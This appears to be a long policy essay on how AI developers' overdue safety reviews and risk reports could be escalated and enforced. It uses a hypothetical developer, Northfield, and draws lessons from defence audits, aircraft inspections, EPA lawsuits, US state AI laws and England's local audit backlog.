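> We would like to move the March risk report to June so that it can cover our new model, which launches in May. One full report will be more useful to readers than two in quick succession. Nothing significant has changed since September, so the delay adds no risk. I have approved the new date.

Northfield can still report on its existing models in March, though readers might prefer a single report that also covers the new one. The EU Code lets a developer skip a six-monthly update because a more capable model is coming, but only if that model is less than a month away. The request promises the report in June without giving an exact date, and the report will probably be delayed again if the launch is. The person approving the delay also runs the launch, and the request includes no interim safeguards, public notice or count of earlier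 extensions.

The claim that nothing has changed is the most worrying part of the request, because one purpose of the report is to find out whether anything has. Anthropic could have made the same claim in good faith about its contractor platforms in February 2026, when the filters on those platforms had been off for nine months. The committee should refuse the request and tell Northfield to publish on 1 March and to cover the new model in a separate analysis when it launches.

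## What should follow when a review is overdue

If Northfield's committee refuses the extension and no report has arrived by the end of 1 March, the default rule determines who bears the consequences of the delay. Other fields have tried several such rules, with very different results.

| Default rule | Example | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | xAI's safety framework, 2025 | The public |
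| The review counts as complete | Cost audits of US defence contractors | Whoever the review was meant to protect |
| Permission lapses | Annual inspections of US aircraft | The owner, who needs the inspection |
| Outsiders may sue | Five-year reviews of US air quality standards | The public until a court steps in, then the late agency |

### Nothing happens

xAI published its final framework about three months after its own deadline and, as far as anyone outside can tell, paid no penalty beyond some bad press. This is the normal result when a company misses a voluntary date.

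Companies can also ignore reviews that finish on time. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports on leading AI models and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Some companies probably fixed problems quietly, so 86% is an upper limit on how often they did nothing.

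The study also looked for responses from policymakers. It found some for 40 of 211 findings, but only one involved binding action. Secrecy is a less likely explanation here, because governments seldom hide binding action. The study covers completed evaluations, not late ones, but a developer that can ignore a finding without visible consequences has little reason to worry about a missing report.

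### The review counts as complete

The US Department of Defense reimburses some contractors for their costs, and auditors check the claims afterwards. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that these audits were finished an average of 885 days after a contractor sent an adequate claim, and that 747 of those days passed before the auditors started. Contractors had to keep old contracts open for years while they waited.

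Congress responded with section 803 of the defence authorization act for 2018. Auditors now have one year from receiving a qualifying claim to issue their findings. If they miss that deadline, the law treats the audit as complete and forbids further audit work. The Secretary of Defense can waive the deadline in a particular case if the head of the audit agency asks in writing.

Treating an overdue audit as passed moves the cost of delay from the contractor to the taxpayer, who may never learn whether a claim was inflated. That can be fair when the government's own auditors cause the delay. It would usually be a bad rule for AI developers, because a developer controls the model, the records and the staff whom reviewers need to interview, and could pass its review by answering questions slowly.

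An automatic closing date might make sense if a government evaluator were holding up a launch after the developer had handed over everything it owed, because the date would push the evaluator to finish. Even then, the public record should list the review as "closed without findings", not "passed", much as England's backstop dates can leave a public body with a disclaimed audit opinion instead of a clean one.

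### Permission lapses

Under US aviation rules, most small private aircraft may not fly unless an authorised inspector has approved them within the previous 12 calendar months. Once that period ends, the owner must keep the aircraft on the ground, even if its condition has not changed. The burden falls on the owner, who can prevent the delay by booking the inspection on time.

The rules leave some room for practical problems. An owner can ask for a special permit to fly to a place that does inspections. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or are used for paid lessons also need an inspection after every 100 hours of flying. A pilot may exceed that limit by up to ten hours to reach an inspector, but the extra hours count towards the next 100, so the following inspection isn't delayed.

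The same kind of rule would give an AI developer a strong reason to finish its reviews on time. Suppose Northfield had planned to launch a model on 15 March and expected sales of $2 million a day. If the rule bars it from releasing anything until it finishes its overdue risk report, and it finishes on 10 April, the launch slips by 26 days and Northfield loses or postpones $52 million in sales. By comparison, the maximum fine for a first violation under any of the state laws on frontier AI is $1 million.

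The drawback is that a freeze adds to the financial pressure to curtail reviews. Managers with $2 million a day at stake will press reviewers to sign something, and writing a report is much quicker than carrying out a review. If the freeze ends when a document appears, the developer gains most from the thinnest document that qualifies.

Aviation has a partial answer. The inspector signs personally and can lose the authority to inspect. An inspector who finds defects gives the owner a signed list of them, and the aircraft stays on the ground until someone fixes them. The inspection still counts as complete, so nobody has to pretend the defects don't exist in order to finish it.

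An AI developer could do the same by ending the freeze when the reviewers certify that they have run the agreed tests, whatever the results. Bad results would then go to the people who decide on releases. If the freeze ended only after good results, a reviewer would seem more helpful for hiding bad results than for reporting them, because reporting them would prolong the freeze.

Withdrawing a popular AI model over an overdue review could disrupt hospitals and businesses that had no part in the delay, whereas grounding an aircraft mostly affects its owner. It might also force those customers back to an older model with weaker safeguards. A freeze on new releases, new tools and wider access avoids most of this harm, so it should come well before any restriction on what customers already use.

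### Outsiders may sue

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards for common air pollutants at least every five years. If the agency misses the deadline, anyone may sue it after giving 60 days' notice. A court can order the EPA to finish by a set date, but the agency still decides the content of the decision.

The EPA has often missed its five-year deadline. It completed reviews of the ozone standards in 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, and of the standards for particulate matter (soot and other fine particles) in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. All six gaps between reviews were longer than five years, and they averaged 7.7 years.

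The delay was far worse for lead, since the EPA set a standard in 1978 and did not finish reviewing it until 2008. The Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued in 2004, and a federal court ordered a timetable the following year. When it finished the review, the EPA made the standard ten times stricter. The EPA also made its 2012 decision on particulate matter and its 2015 decision on ozone under court-ordered deadlines.

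The suits ended delays that the EPA might have let run for years more, but they did not make the agency punctual. It had faced the threat of a suit throughout and kept missing dates anyway, perhaps because losing meant little more than having to do the overdue work.

Court action is too slow for most AI reviews. About four years passed between the lead suit and the finished review, and in that time a developer with a six-month interval would owe eight reports. Suits would fit an annual audit better. They also need a definite date, so a plaintiff could not enforce a promise to review something "regularly".

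New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over violations, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general. Illinois added its exclusion by amendment, according to the Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs. A narrower right to ask a court for a completion date, but not for money, would address the usual fear of large payouts, though nobody appears to have proposed it for AI developers.

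### Who hears about it inside the company

Anthropic's policy names a Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and interprets unclear passages. The officer and the chief executive both approve each Risk Report, so an overdue report would go first to someone who is partly responsible for it.

Anthropic's staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously without going through the officer. They have more than one recipient to choose from, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the person who made the report.

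The board receives an update on these reports every quarter. It hears sooner only if Anthropic finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. In that case, Anthropic can also choose to tell the public.

Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027. If it is missing on 15 February and an employee complains that day, the company might well conclude that a few weeks' delay poses no material safety risk. The complaint could then wait up to three months for the next quarterly update. Directors would probably notice earlier, since they are supposed to receive each Risk Report once it is approved, but the policy would not require them to act.

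The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. This power is little help when the report doesn't exist yet, and the policy doesn't let the Trust order the company to publish one. In the meantime, the Trust could sensibly ask someone to identify which parts of the previous report are out of date.

OpenAI's arrangements are broadly similar. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions and demand reports. Employees can raise suspected violations under a separate policy. Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company applies the framework.

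None of these three documents sets a number of days after which an overdue review goes to someone more senior. Anthropic's quarterly update comes closest, but its timing does not depend on the review's due date.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires all large developers to give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report violations of the Act or serious dangers. The developer must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the disclosure.

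Illinois has copied this. New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But if a company promised a report only in a voluntary policy, delivering it late may not violate any of these laws, so the legal channel might not cover the delay.

### What regulators can do about a missed review

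| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Relevant duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York | Attorney general | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

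The state laws punish a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, or fails to follow its own framework. Skipping the yearly framework review may not count as failing to publish if the review would have led to no changes, because the developer had no new document to publish. The attorney general would then have to argue that the developer broke its own framework.

That argument should usually be available, because each framework must describe how the company will revisit and update it. The argument is much stronger if the framework gives a date. Regulators who want to be able to enforce the schedule should check each framework for dates now, before any review is overdue.

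Illinois has a clearer rule for audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, makes failing to have an independent audit a violation in itself. It also bars the developer from making the auditor's pay depend on the result, which removes one way of paying for a superficial audit. Its weakness is that it sets no completion date, so the attorney general would have to decide when an unfinished audit counts as a failure to have one.

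California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, where the maximum for a first violation also fell to $1 million from $10 million, and the maximum for later ones fell to $3 million from $30 million.

A $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue, even for a developer right at the laws' $500 million annual revenue threshold. An attorney general might be able to count several violations, but the publicity would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

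A low maximum fine matters most when the review itself could be damaging. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A company that expected a very bad audit might rather pay a $1 million fine than be audited. Skipping the audit would itself invite an investigation, but the fine alone might not deter the company.

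From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which gives the company's owners, addresses and contact people. Permission therefore lapses when this statement is out of date, but the states should have tied it to a current safety review instead.

Developers must renew their statements every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the details change materially. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the fine for not having a statement at up to $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, and Illinois sets the same fine. Sixty days without a statement could therefore cost a developer $60,000, while an overdue safety audit does not affect its right to operate. Illinois could fix this fairly easily by refusing to renew a developer's statement until it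 has filed its latest audit report.

New York is also stricter about schedules. In California, a developer can change the schedule for its internal-use summaries by writing to the state, but under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state office has to agree to the change. An official who thinks twelve months is too long can therefore object before the developer skips its first quarterly summary.

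The Commission has much stronger powers under the EU AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict the model or take it off the market. But it enforces the Act, not the voluntary Code of Practice, so a late report under the Code isn't automatically punishable. The company would lose some of the benefit of signing the Code, and the Commission could ask how else it is complying with the Act.

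By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any of these authorities had penalised a developer over a missed review. New York and Illinois could not have done so yet. California had been able to act for eleven months and the Commission for four, and either may have sent private warnings. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers could be an early test of whether California will enforce a company's own framework.

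### The case for disclosure laws, and the reply

All three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Companies write their own safety rules, publish them and must then follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the case for this approach. AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones early, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. Disclosure produces that evidence while leaving the methods to the companies, which have most of the expertise.

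The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California build up its capacity to check what companies say. Some of the people involved now have a stake in the result. One author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author works for the state office that receives developers' confidential summaries.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be a poor model for federal law. The group mainly objects that nobody systematically verifies compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It adds that the law sets no minimum standard for a framework, and that a company can drop a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy".

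SB 53 provides for little verification, as its critics say. It requires no inspections or audits, although an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. Illinois has since shown that a state can add audits while keeping the disclosure model.

Disclosure is better at exposing late reports than poor ones, because anyone who knows the due date can see that a public report is missing, whereas it takes an expert with access to tell whether a report is any good. Disclosure fails when the document is confidential, as California's internal-use summaries are.

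The complaint about dropped commitments is the most serious for a review schedule. If Northfield's six-month report were in its SB 53 framework, Northfield could change the interval to twelve months on 28 February, one day before the deadline. It would then have until 30 March to publish the new text and its reasons. A short amendment could prevent this by applying a longer interval only after the current review is complete.

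### What Congress might add

Proposals in Washington now go beyond disclosure. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. By early December, three serious bills were under consideration. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

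The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the proposals. As introduced in July, it would license independent organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties. An overdue report alone would rarely amount to such a risk, so the secretary would need another power to deal with ordinary lateness.

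Federal law could also have weakened the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audits should continue whichever bill passes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would apply the aircraft rule to launches and make it very expensive for a company to miss a pre-release review. It would do less to keep six-monthly reports on schedule for models already on sale, unless the approval expired and the company had to renew it.

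The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a review falling behind well before its due date. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline in November, and a discussion draft followed. Most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

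A weaker bill is also possible. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules. It calls the scope and timing of those rules uncertain under divided government, so nobody planning a review for 2027 should count on a federal deadline.

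Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline is only for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it in December and still have no audit for much of 2027.

### A ladder for a six-month report

Since no law or company policy supplies a timetable, a developer has to write its own. The best time to write it is before any review is late, when managers don't yet know whose launch it will delay. Northfield's timetable for the risk report due on 1 March 2027 could look like the one below, with each restriction staying in force until the review is complete.

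| Date | Northfield tells | Northfield publishes | New restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January (30 days before) | The chief executive and head of product, who get the reviewers' forecast of the finishing date | The due date and the areas the report will cover | Nobody may lengthen this interval or drop an agreed test |
| 15 February (14 days before) | The board's risk committee, if the forecast is after 1 March | Nothing | No launch date earlier than the forecast finishing date |
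| 22 February (7 days before) | The risk committee, which receives any request for an extension by this date | The committee's decision and reasons, before 1 March | Any conditions the committee attaches |
| 1 March (due date) | The whole board and all staff who normally see the full report | A notice that the report is overdue, the finished sections and a list of unfinished tests | No new models, new tools or wider access |
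| 15 March (14 days after) | The full board, which must meet, and an outside reviewer | The board's explanation and a new date | No use of new models in AI research inside the company |
| 31 March (30 days after) | State and EU regulators, whether or not the law requires it | The draft report with its gaps marked, and the outside reviewer's comments | No new large training run |
| 30 April (60 days after) | Customers | The reviewers' signed statement of what they still don't know | Northfield switches off the features that the unfinished tests should have covered |

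The company secretary should send the notices, because that person runs neither the launch nor the review. The dates determine when each notice goes out, so no junior employee has to decide whether a delay is serious enough to report to the board.

If the committee grants an extension, the later steps count from the new date. An extension to 15 March would move the first freeze to that day, unless the committee made an earlier freeze a condition of the extension. The following report would still be due on 1 September.

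Suppose the committee refuses an extension and the cyberattack tests are unfinished on 1 March. The launch planned for 15 March cannot go ahead, and the board has to meet that day and explain the delay. On 31 March readers get the draft with the cyberattack results left blank. On 10 April the reviewers certify that they have completed all the agreed tests, and the restrictions end. The new model still has to pass its own release review.

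The later restrictions exist because a ban on launches has little effect when no launch is planned. Northfield might go three months between releases and hardly notice the ban. It would notice losing access to new models for its own research, and a delayed training run could set it back more than a delayed product.

The last step is meant to restrict only what the missing tests cover. If only the cyberattack tests are missing after 60 days, Northfield would switch off the features that let its models probe other people's computer systems, but keep its translation service running. If the missing tests concern behavior that could affect any use of the model, such as deceiving users, switching off one feature would not be enough, and the board would have to choose between limiting the model to supervised work and withdrawing it.

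Repairs should be exempt from the freeze, because blocking a security fix would make people less safe. The outside reviewer should confirm that an update only repairs a fault. Otherwise, a developer could release a new model during the freeze by including a few security fixes in it.

Managers will still be tempted to end the freeze with a superficial review. Three parts of the ladder make that harder: the list of tests is fixed on 30 January, the reviewers certify the work by name, and an unfavourable report lifts the restrictions as quickly as a favourable one. Spot checks of the test records would also help. A determined company could still get around these safeguards, but several people would have to sign false statements.

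Northfield could delete the ladder in February if it were only an internal policy. Putting it in the framework published under SB 53 would let California's attorney general penalise the company for ignoring it. That legal risk gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the ladder out, and a developer that voluntarily adopts a strict one takes on a risk that its rivals avoid. A law requiring every large developer to have some timetable for overdue reviews, even a gentler one, would remove that disadvantage.

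## Clearing a backlog of overdue reviews

An escalation timetable like Northfield's deals with one late report. A developer that has missed several in a row must also decide what to do about the overdue reports, while it needs the same reviewers for the next one. English local government had this problem on a much larger scale, and its attempt to fix it is unusually well documented.

Councils, police and fire bodies, and similar authorities in England must publish annual accounts with an independent auditor's opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. For 2015–16, 97% did so on time. *Progress update* (2023), by the National Audit Office, which audits central government, shows how quickly that share fell.

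| Accounts for | Published on time | Months for the auditors' final work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 97% | 3 |
| 2016–17 | 95% | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 87% | 2 |
| 2018–19 | 57% | 2 |
| 2019–20 | 45% | 3 |
| 2020–21 | 9% | 2 |
| 2021–22 | 12% | 4 |

For 2022–23 the figure was 1%, according to *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*, a government page.

### How the audits fell behind

In 2015 the government abolished the Audit Commission, which had overseen local audit, and divided responsibilities such as appointing auditors and inspecting their work among several organisations. Nobody was in charge of the whole system. From 2018–19 private firms did the audits under new contracts, and price counted for half the marks in the bidding. Grant Thornton, one of the main firms, accepts in *After the backstop* (2025) that fees were too low, that too few firms shared the work and that some of them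 did not invest enough in it.

Each audit also took more work. Councils had taken on more complicated and commercial ventures, which auditors had to examine. After a series of corporate failures, the regulator pressed auditors to check more, especially the value of council land, buildings and pensions.

Both the audit firms and the councils' own finance teams were short of experienced people. Only a "key audit partner" may sign off a council's accounts. Between spring 2021 and the start of 2023, 20 people registered as key audit partners, but the total rose only from 98 to 99.

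The government had also moved the deadline forward from 30 September to 31 July, starting with the 2017–18 accounts. These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The pandemic made things worse but can't have started the collapse, because the on-time rate had already fallen to 57% in July 2019. When the government doubled the auditors' final period from two months to four, the rate rose only from 9% to 12%.

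The backlog of local audits caused further delays, because auditors who were still finishing old audits could not start new ones. On 30 November 2022, 632 audit opinions were overdue, and 221 of them were for accounts from 2020–21 or earlier. *Local Audit Backlog Rebuilding Assurance*, a briefing from the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reports that the total peaked at 918 on 30 September 2023. About half of those became overdue that day, when almost every local body missed the deadline for 2022–23.

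### Closing audits that nobody had finished

In July 2023 a minister told MPs that, by the time auditors finished the delayed audits, the results would offer little if any assurance about a council's current position. Grant Thornton reports that there was broad agreement on this. The government therefore decided to close the old audits, complete or not. Its regulations took effect on 30 September 2024, and the procedure has five steps:

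1. The council publishes draft accounts early enough for the public to inspect them for 30 working days before the backstop date.
2. The auditor does as much work as possible and gives an opinion by that date. If there is too little evidence, this is a disclaimed opinion.
3. The council publishes the accounts with the opinion. If it misses the date, it must publish an explanation. It must also send a copy to the minister, unless it is exempt (for instance, because the auditor is still considering a serious objection to the accounts).
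4. The government publishes a list of the non-exempt bodies that missed the date.
5. Over the following years, the auditor rebuilds the missing evidence a part at a time.

The first backstop date, 13 December 2024, covered every outstanding year up to 2022–23. Each of the next five years has its own date, and the last is 30 November 2028.

The published lists help show who caused a delay. They name the audit firm and record whether the council published its drafts in time and whether the auditor delivered an opinion in time. About two-thirds of the 68 bodies on the first list published late even though their auditor had met the deadline. Many of those bodies had only logistical problems.

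Even when auditors disclaimed an opinion on a council's accounts, they still had to report on whether the council had proper arrangements for getting value for money, so readers might at least learn that it was running out of money. The Financial Reporting Council also asks auditors to make clear when the backstop date caused a disclaimer. If a council withheld evidence or published its accounts very late, the auditor may attribute the disclaimer to the council's managers instead.

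### Results at each date

| Accounts for | Backstop date | Published by that date | Published by 9 March 2026 | Disclaimed because of the backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years up to 2022–23 | 13 December 2024 | 84% | 99% | Nearly 400 opinions, at about 200 bodies |
| 2023–24 | 28 February 2025 | 87% | 97% | 217 at the date, 243 a year later |
| 2024–25 | 27 February 2026 | 91% | 93% | 188 at the date, with 36 opinions still to come |

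Publication clearly improved, but the deadline was also much easier to meet than before the collapse. Councils had about 11 months after the end of the financial year to publish their 2024–25 accounts, compared with six months in 2015–16. Even the last backstop date allows eight months.

The figures for disclaimed opinions in the two most recent years come from PSAA (Public Sector Audit Appointments), the company that appoints auditors for most of these bodies. *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, compares 188 in the latest year with 243 the year before. This overstates the improvement, because the 243 includes opinions that arrived after the backstop date. Auditors delivered 31 opinions for 2023–24 during the following year and disclaimed 26 of them. Excluding those 26 gives a fairer comparison of 217 with 188, and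 ICAEW expects the final totals to be similar.

Clean opinions rose only from 179 to 183. The main improvement was that qualified opinions due to the backstop rose from eight to 43. In a qualified opinion, the auditor vouches for most of the accounts and identifies the part that is wrong or lacks evidence.

The deadlines also pushed much of the work into the last weeks before the backstop date. Auditors had delivered only 101 of the 457 opinions for 2024–25 by the end of December, according to PSAA's *December 2025 audit opinion data*. They delivered another 320 in the eight weeks before the backstop date. Nobody has shown that the last opinions were worse, but a developer that adopts a backstop date should expect the same rush and spot-check the reviews that finish last.

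### Figures that count different things

Official figures for the 2024–25 accounts appear to conflict, mostly because they count different bodies or different events.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 91% | Bodies that had published their audited accounts by the backstop date, out of close to 500 |
| 92% | Opinions that auditors had delivered by then, out of the 457 bodies in PSAA's scheme |
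| 41% | Disclaimers caused by the backstop (188), as a share of all 457 bodies |
| 45% | Apparently all disclaimers (190), as a share of the 421 opinions delivered |

The 45% comes from *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* (McGovern, 2026), a statement by Alison McGovern, the local government minister. The statement gives this as a share of "bodies", but the share is 45% only if the 36 bodies without an opinion are excluded.

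The 1% for 2022–23 isn't comparable with the 84% either. It is the share of audits that met the original deadline in September 2023, whereas the 84% is the share of bodies that had published everything they owed by a date more than 14 months later, when a disclaimed opinion was enough.

### Why one missing year weakens the next

An auditor can rarely give a clean opinion in the year after a disclaimer. The Financial Reporting Council explains why with the example of a local council that has £100 at the end of the year. If it started with £50, it gained £50, but if it started with £10, it gained £90. An auditor who can confirm only the closing £100 can't tell which gain is correct.

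The damage lasts longer than one year because accounts also print the previous year's figures for comparison. The regulator expected many councils with disclaimed accounts for 2022–23 to recover like this:

- **2023–24, disclaimed:** the auditor has only begun to rebuild the evidence.
- **2024–25, disclaimed:** the auditor can confirm the closing balances, but not all the opening ones.
- **2025–26, qualified:** the opening and closing balances are sound, but the previous year's figures are not.
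- **2026–27, clean:** the auditor can confirm everything.

Auditors can regain assurance over some balances faster than others. The National Audit Office's *Rebuilding of assurance following a disclaimed audit opinion* (2024) tells auditors to decide balance by balance what evidence they need. They can often check short-term debts from current records without knowing last year's figure. A council's reserves are much harder to check because each year's total depends on all the years before it. The auditor may have to test income and spending for the years without assurance, and the council may have lost those records by then.

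The gap also affected the Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the finances of more than 10,000 public bodies. The National Audit Office reported that only 43 of England's 426 local authorities supplied reliable data for 2022–23, while 196 sent unaudited figures and 187 sent nothing. The head of the National Audit Office declined to give an audit opinion on that year's accounts, for the first time, and has done the same for the two following years.

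Eichler (2025) reports in *Council audit backlog prevents national accounts sign off* that the number of councils with adequately audited data fell to 16 out of 407 for 2023–24. Many more councils got clean opinions for that year, but probably too late for the national accounts. More councils sent data for 2024–25, but the National Audit Office still counted 280 submissions that were unaudited or came with a disclaimer.

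The Local Government Association, which represents councils, suggested leaving them out of the 2024–25 national accounts. That might have produced a better audit opinion, but the accounts would no longer have covered the whole of government. An AI developer could similarly make a company-wide risk report look better by leaving out the models nobody has reviewed.

### Why the recovery is slow

The government had hoped to confine most disclaimers caused by the backstop dates to the first two years, ending with the 2024–25 accounts. But in December 2025, McGovern (2025) told Parliament that many councils would also receive disclaimed opinions for 2025–26 and 2026–27, and that the government now aimed to clear them all by the end of 2027–28.

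McGovern blamed the size of the backlog, the limited capacity of auditors and councils, and accounting rules that were still too complex. These are largely the original causes. The backstop dates cleared the old audits but didn't add auditors or simplify the accounts, and rebuilding the evidence was extra work. The government offered 213 bodies up to £49 million towards the cost, an average of up to £230,000 each.

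Some councils may never recover through ordinary auditing. Bill Butler, then the government's preferred candidate to chair a new oversight body, told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing* (2026) that it was very hard to see how councils with three or more years of disclaimers would recover without specific intervention. Grant Thornton suggests that the law could set a council's balances where records are inadequate and there is no alternative. Auditors could then start from an agreed figure, although nobody would know whether it was right.

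The new Local Audit Office launched on 1 December 2026 (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). Ministers can ask it to examine councils that are persistently late, and it will take over the backstop programme in April 2027. It restores some of the central leadership that local audit lost in 2015.

Closing the old audits was still probably the right decision. Extensions had failed for years, and an opinion on a council's 2019 finances is of limited use in 2024. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many councils would have received clean opinions if their auditors had been allowed to finish. Anyone copying the method should plan for the years of rebuilding as well as for the closing date.

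### Three ways to clear a developer's backlog

Suppose Northfield has published no risk report since 1 September 2026. By April 2028 it has missed three, and the next is due on 1 September 2028. Each report takes 48 reviewer-weeks, and Northfield has 72 available every six months. It can write the missed reports, skip them and write only the current one, or merge them all into a single report.

**Writing the old reports** gives every period a full review, but it is slow. If Northfield keeps up with new reports, it has 24 reviewer-weeks left every six months. The three old reports need 144, so clearing them takes three years.

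The order of the reports matters too. Northfield can complete three in the first year. If it starts with the oldest, it clears the three overdue reports but misses the two that fall due that year. If it starts with the new ones, it completes both and one old report. Two reports are overdue at the end of the year either way, but the public learns about the models people are using only if the new reports come first.

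**Skipping to the current report** provides up-to-date information quickly and leaves reviewers time for other work, but it misses any failure that has since stopped. In May 2026, for example, reviewers who checked only the current state of Anthropic's contractor platforms would have found the filters working and missed the months when they were off.

Skipping is also the easiest method to abuse. A developer that expects an embarrassing report could miss the deadline, fix the problem quietly and publish a favourable report six months later.

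**Merging the reports** means adding a look-back over each missed period to the current review. If each of the three look-backs takes six reviewer-weeks, the merged report needs 66 reviewer-weeks, just within the 72 available. Northfield loses depth, because a look-back of six reviewer-weeks can't replace a full review of 48. Merging can also obscure the three missed deadlines, so all three should still count as missed. If the September report is on time, Northfield will have met one of its four deadlines, or 25%.

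For most developers, the merged report is the best choice, with current models first and a strict limit on time spent reviewing past periods. A full review of an old period makes sense if there are signs of serious harm in it. It may also be unavoidable if the law requires a separate audit for each year.

A review covering 2027 is still useful even if Northfield has retired the models it was using then. Northfield may have kept their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which someone could steal or put back into use. It may have trained newer models on their outputs, and the same filters and access rules may now protect their replacements. Anyone who obtained dangerous help in 2027 also still has it.

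The National Audit Office's method of deciding balance by balance what evidence is needed works well here. Northfield can test its current filters and models without old records. It needs logs to find out whether the filters ran in 2027, who had access and whether anyone misused the models. To measure what an old model could do, it needs the weights and the original settings. It can't recover some things, such as what managers would have decided if they had seen a report in time.

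Before choosing a method, Northfield should therefore stop any routine deletion of logs, test records and old models. Privacy rules may require it to delete some user data anyway, in which case reviewers should examine that data first. In the merged report, an entry for one missed period could read:

> We never completed the report due on 1 September 2027 because we had moved the reviewers to a launch. We have now searched the misuse logs for March to August 2027 and found that one filter was off for 11 days. We found no misuse in that time. We could not retest the model we were selling then because we had deleted its weights. Our reviewers therefore give no opinion on its risks.

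If the log search is unfinished on 1 September 2028, Northfield should publish the current review and mark the unfinished periods "no opinion". Otherwise the old reports will delay the new one, which is how England's backlog grew.

### Where the comparison with accounts fails

A developer can recover faster than a council, because model test results don't depend on the previous year's figures as reserves do. Northfield can measure what its current model can do without knowing what last year's model could do. One good review can therefore restore most of the public's knowledge of the current risk, without the four years it takes a council to return to a clean audit opinion.

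The exception is a claim that depends on an earlier review. If Northfield says its new model is "no more dangerous than the last one", but nobody reviewed the last one, the claim has no baseline. A trigger that compares a new model with earlier ones has the same weakness, because it relies on sound analyses of those earlier models. Northfield can avoid the problem by testing the new model against a fixed danger threshold.

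An old model can become easier to assess if the developer keeps it, because researchers find better ways to draw out its abilities, whereas old financial accounts get harder to audit as records disappear. A late review of a model may therefore be more accurate than one done on time, but it comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

A gap in safety reviews can do more lasting harm than a gap in council audits. A council whose auditor disclaims an opinion keeps running its services and can correct its figures later. If a missed safety review would have caught a model that helps people make weapons, a later review can't undo that help. Recording "no opinion" is therefore a reasonable way to close an overdue review of a past period, but it shouldn't lift any restriction on the models in use now.

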